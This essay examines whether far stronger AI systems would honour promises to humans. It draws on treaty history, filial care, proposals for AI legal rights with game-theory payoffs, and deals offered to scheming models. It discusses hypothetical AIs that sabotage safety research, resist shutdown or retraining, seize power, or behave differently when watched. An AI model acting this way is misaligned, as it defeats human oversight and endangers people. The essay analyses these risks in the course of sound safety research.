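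### Treaties between unequal powers

Yudkowsky and Soares cite broken treaties as evidence that even humans often fail to act honourably once they are much stronger than the other side. The history of the Cherokee supports this. In 1791 the United States, then a weak new republic poorly placed to fight another frontier war, guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not given up. In 1838, when it was far stronger, its soldiers forced most of those who remained to move west, and thousands died. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Mir Jafar, an army commander in Bengal who helped the East India Company win the battle of Plassey in 1757 by holding back his troops. The Company made him ruler, then deposed him three years later. It later restored him, but soon became the effective ruler of Bengal itself.

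Stronger powers have kept promises too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some Europeans mostly honoured their agreements with tribes that still exist, and that many rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters. In 1794 the United States wanted to keep the Six Nations of the Haudenosaunee out of a war in the Ohio country, so it signed a treaty recognising their lands and promising them goods every year. It still sends them cloth, though it has had nothing to fear from them for about two centuries. But in the 1960s it built a dam that flooded thousands of acres the treaty had guaranteed to the Seneca, one of the six nations.

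A more demanding promise has survived in Washington State, where treaties of the 1850s reserved the tribes' right to fish. The state restricted their fishing for decades, until a federal court ruled in 1974 that they were entitled to up to half of the harvestable fish. The tribes could never have forced the state to comply, but they won because the stronger side was used to obeying its courts.

These cases show that the stronger side doesn't always default, but not how often it does. The cloth deliveries probably continued because the cloth was cheap, and the fishing rights because American institutions upheld them. A superintelligence might also give up little by providing humans a small benefit, but it would need its own reason to do so, since human courts could not compel it.

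### Regarding people as parents

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in his essay *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong* that the most important work is to raise "our AGI mind children" well enough. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one reader replied with King Lear's line about the pain of having a thankless child.

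In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that children's care for their parents has special evolutionary causes, none of which is likely to apply to an AI. Almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. Human children need years of care, and they grow up in groups where they can be useful before they are adults. Old people can mind children and pass on knowledge, so someone who kept a parent alive was often helping his own brothers, sisters or children.

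This explains well why filial care evolved, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which might learn filial norms from human writing, as they might learn honour. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI won't simply absorb human preferences, because training connects its preferences to ours in tangled and unpredictable ways. The human record also gives some reason for doubt, since many of the societies in Glascock's sample killed or neglected old people who had become decrepit.

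An AI that fully understood human gratitude might also conclude that it owed its makers little if they had built it only for their own ends. Anthropic compares itself to a parent, but says it has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and also has a commercial incentive. It promises to explain its reasoning to Claude, give weight to Claude's interests, ask for its views on major decisions that might affect it, and allow it more autonomy as trust grows. Keeping these promises would give a later system more reason to be grateful, but wouldn't guarantee that it would be.

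Yudkowsky and Soares think filial feeling in an AI would probably be bad for people. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans came to care about things that were merely associated with reproduction, such as sweet food. An AI whose developers encouraged it to love its parents might similarly come to care about something close to, but different from, their welfare. It might keep people alive against their will, or stop them from having children and give the last generation a modestly comfortable home.

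*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* considers an AI that spends only a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want." That share could still make humanity immensely rich. But if the AI granted every wish, humanity would end as soon as one person wished for it. If it enforced the values of the 2020s forever, people could never outgrow them. The AI's other preferences might also interfere, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

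Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The illustrations don't establish how likely a bad outcome is, but they do show that a lasting motive is not enough. A devoted son may lock his confused mother indoors to keep her safe, but the neighbours can object and a court can intervene. Nobody could intervene for people in the care of a superintelligence. The best safeguard would be an AI that wanted to do what people meant and let them correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is possible in principle but well beyond present methods, especially for developers in a hurry.

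### Legal rights that keep exchange worthwhile

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) do not count on good will from either side. They note that people have rarely granted rights out of kindness when doing so required sacrifice, and that factory farming remains legal and common even though animals can suffer. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations already can.

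They are concerned with misaligned AIs, which pursue goals people don't want. Under present law a company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it, so a misaligned AI has reason to resist, and people have reason to act first. A single contract promising peace would not solve this, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts. But the two sides could make many small contracts, in which people might, for example, supply computing power in exchange for a vaccine. The AI's payoffs in the model are as follows.

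| | People trade | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 3 per exchange, for as long as trade lasts | 0 |
| AI attacks | 5,000 once | 1,000 once |

After 1,667 exchanges, trading has brought in more than attacking would have. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But even slight discounting can mean that no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange counts for w times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − w), which is more than the 5,000 from attacking only if w is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. If human work lost value until each exchange brought the AI only 0.3, w would have to be above 0.99994.

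Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side should attack if it is sure the other will. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to the AI in total, and p is the chance that people will trade peacefully. Attacking earns the AI 5,000 if people are peaceful and 1,000 if they attack too, for an average of 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading earns it 6,000p on average, which is better only if p is above 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, p only has to be above about 17%. Salib and Goldstein therefore see legal rights for AI partly as a signal that people intend to trade.

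People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by paying others to do some of it. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if he takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

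Whether a more capable AI would have reason to keep people alive depends on what it is short of. If it lacks computer chips, people are useful to it because they don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, everyone it keeps alive uses some up, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Critics object that comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone, not that it is better than theft. A lawyer, for example, pays her accountant partly because she can't take his house. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that nobody has to trade with people they can rob or force to work. It quotes Yudkowsky's example of European settlers, who could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more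 than the land.

Salib and Goldstein accept this for an AI strong enough to attack while losing almost nothing. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, and that rights would still help with weaker ones. But an AI might use what it earned to become that powerful, so they would attach duties to its rights and deny it any right to privacy, unsupervised copying or self-improvement.

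The proposal prolongs mutual dependence but isn't designed to create a motive that would outlast it. Trade may still have a lasting effect. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. However, neither group has become so strong that it has nothing to lose from a fight.

### Promises that people make to AI systems

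Some researchers propose making deals with an AI before it becomes dangerous. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical model in March 2028 that secretly pursues its own goals but has less than a 1% chance of ever gaining significant control of the future. The model expects a more capable one to replace it. The company offers to fund a foundation that will serve the model's interests. In exchange, the model reveals that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research and reports the security holes it knows about. Most of the money stays in escrow until people can check whether the model kept its side of the deal. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a similar arrangement in which an AI is safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay it afterwards.

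In these deals the AI is the benefactor. It helps first, and people are supposed to repay it once it is obsolete and can no longer help or harm them. The AI therefore has the same reason to doubt that people will repay it as Yudkowsky and Soares have to doubt that a superintelligence would repay its makers.

An AI could reasonably doubt a company's promise to pay it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AIs to test them, and that developers largely control what AIs see and believe. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* likewise describes AIs as very vulnerable to deception. Forethought wants companies to adopt a policy early on stating when they will be honest with AIs. Independent trustees could hold the promised money, so that an AI would not have to trust the company alone. *A taxonomy of barriers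 to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which would avoid most of the problem.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has pledged to keep the weights of every model it deploys for as long as the company exists, including models it no longer needs. Storing files takes little sacrifice, so the pledge resembles the yearly cloth more than the fishing rights.

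Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues in an interview with Rob Wiblin that developers should also make AIs very averse to risk and pay them for their work. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will prefer a guaranteed payment only if that payment is more than 10% of everything. If it values them by their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much to it, anything above 1% is enough. That threshold rises to 4% if the AI thinks people are only half likely to pay. If payment is certain but the AI has a 95% chance of seizing everything, the threshold is about 90%.

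So these deals, too, work only while the AI is fairly weak. Redwood Research expects powerful AIs that always want more resources to ignore such offers and try to take over. The foundation and the contracts would give people a lasting reason to repay an obsolete AI, but wouldn't give a superintelligence a reason to repay people.

Anthropic also tries to instil a motive that does not depend on any bargain. It wants Claude to place value on not undermining human oversight for its own sake, even if Claude rejects the company's reasons. If this worked, the motive could persist after humans had nothing left to offer, though it would be restraint rather than gratitude. Anthropic acknowledges that its training may not produce the values it intends.

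### Practice with partners who can never repay

A self-described layperson argued in a 2026 forum post that most cooperation training teaches AIs only to reciprocate, which will fail once people can no longer give anything back. They proposed training AIs in simulated social worlds that include partners too weak ever to repay them. Examples are a silent turtle, which can't return a favour, and a fierce Chihuahua, which answers kindness with hostility but is too small to do much damage. The post reports no experiment that tests this proposal.

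Whether this could work depends on the reward. An agent rewarded only for its own points would learn to recognise the turtle and ignore it, so meeting many turtles might make the agent worse at helping the weak. The designers would have to reward it for the turtle's welfare. They would then be trying to build a lasting motive, whereas the proposals for rights and deals rely on the AI continuing to need people.

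That motive would be general kindness, since the turtle never did anything for the agent. People might prefer this to gratitude, because it wouldn't depend on whether the AI thought its makers had treated it well. But it would give people no special claim to the AI's help, and an AI that cared equally about all weak creatures might decide there were better uses for the land. To teach gratitude, the designers would need partners like the benefactors who lose their tools in the orchard experiment, and would have to reward the agent for helping these partners more than equally weak ones that had never helped it.

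Yudkowsky and Soares's objection would still apply, because the agent might learn a motive that resembled kindness or gratitude only in the training worlds. Researchers could test for this by introducing unfamiliar kinds of powerless partners, making the agent give up more to help, and letting the partners refuse help they didn't want. They would have to run these tests while they could still switch the agent off, and a capable agent might know that.
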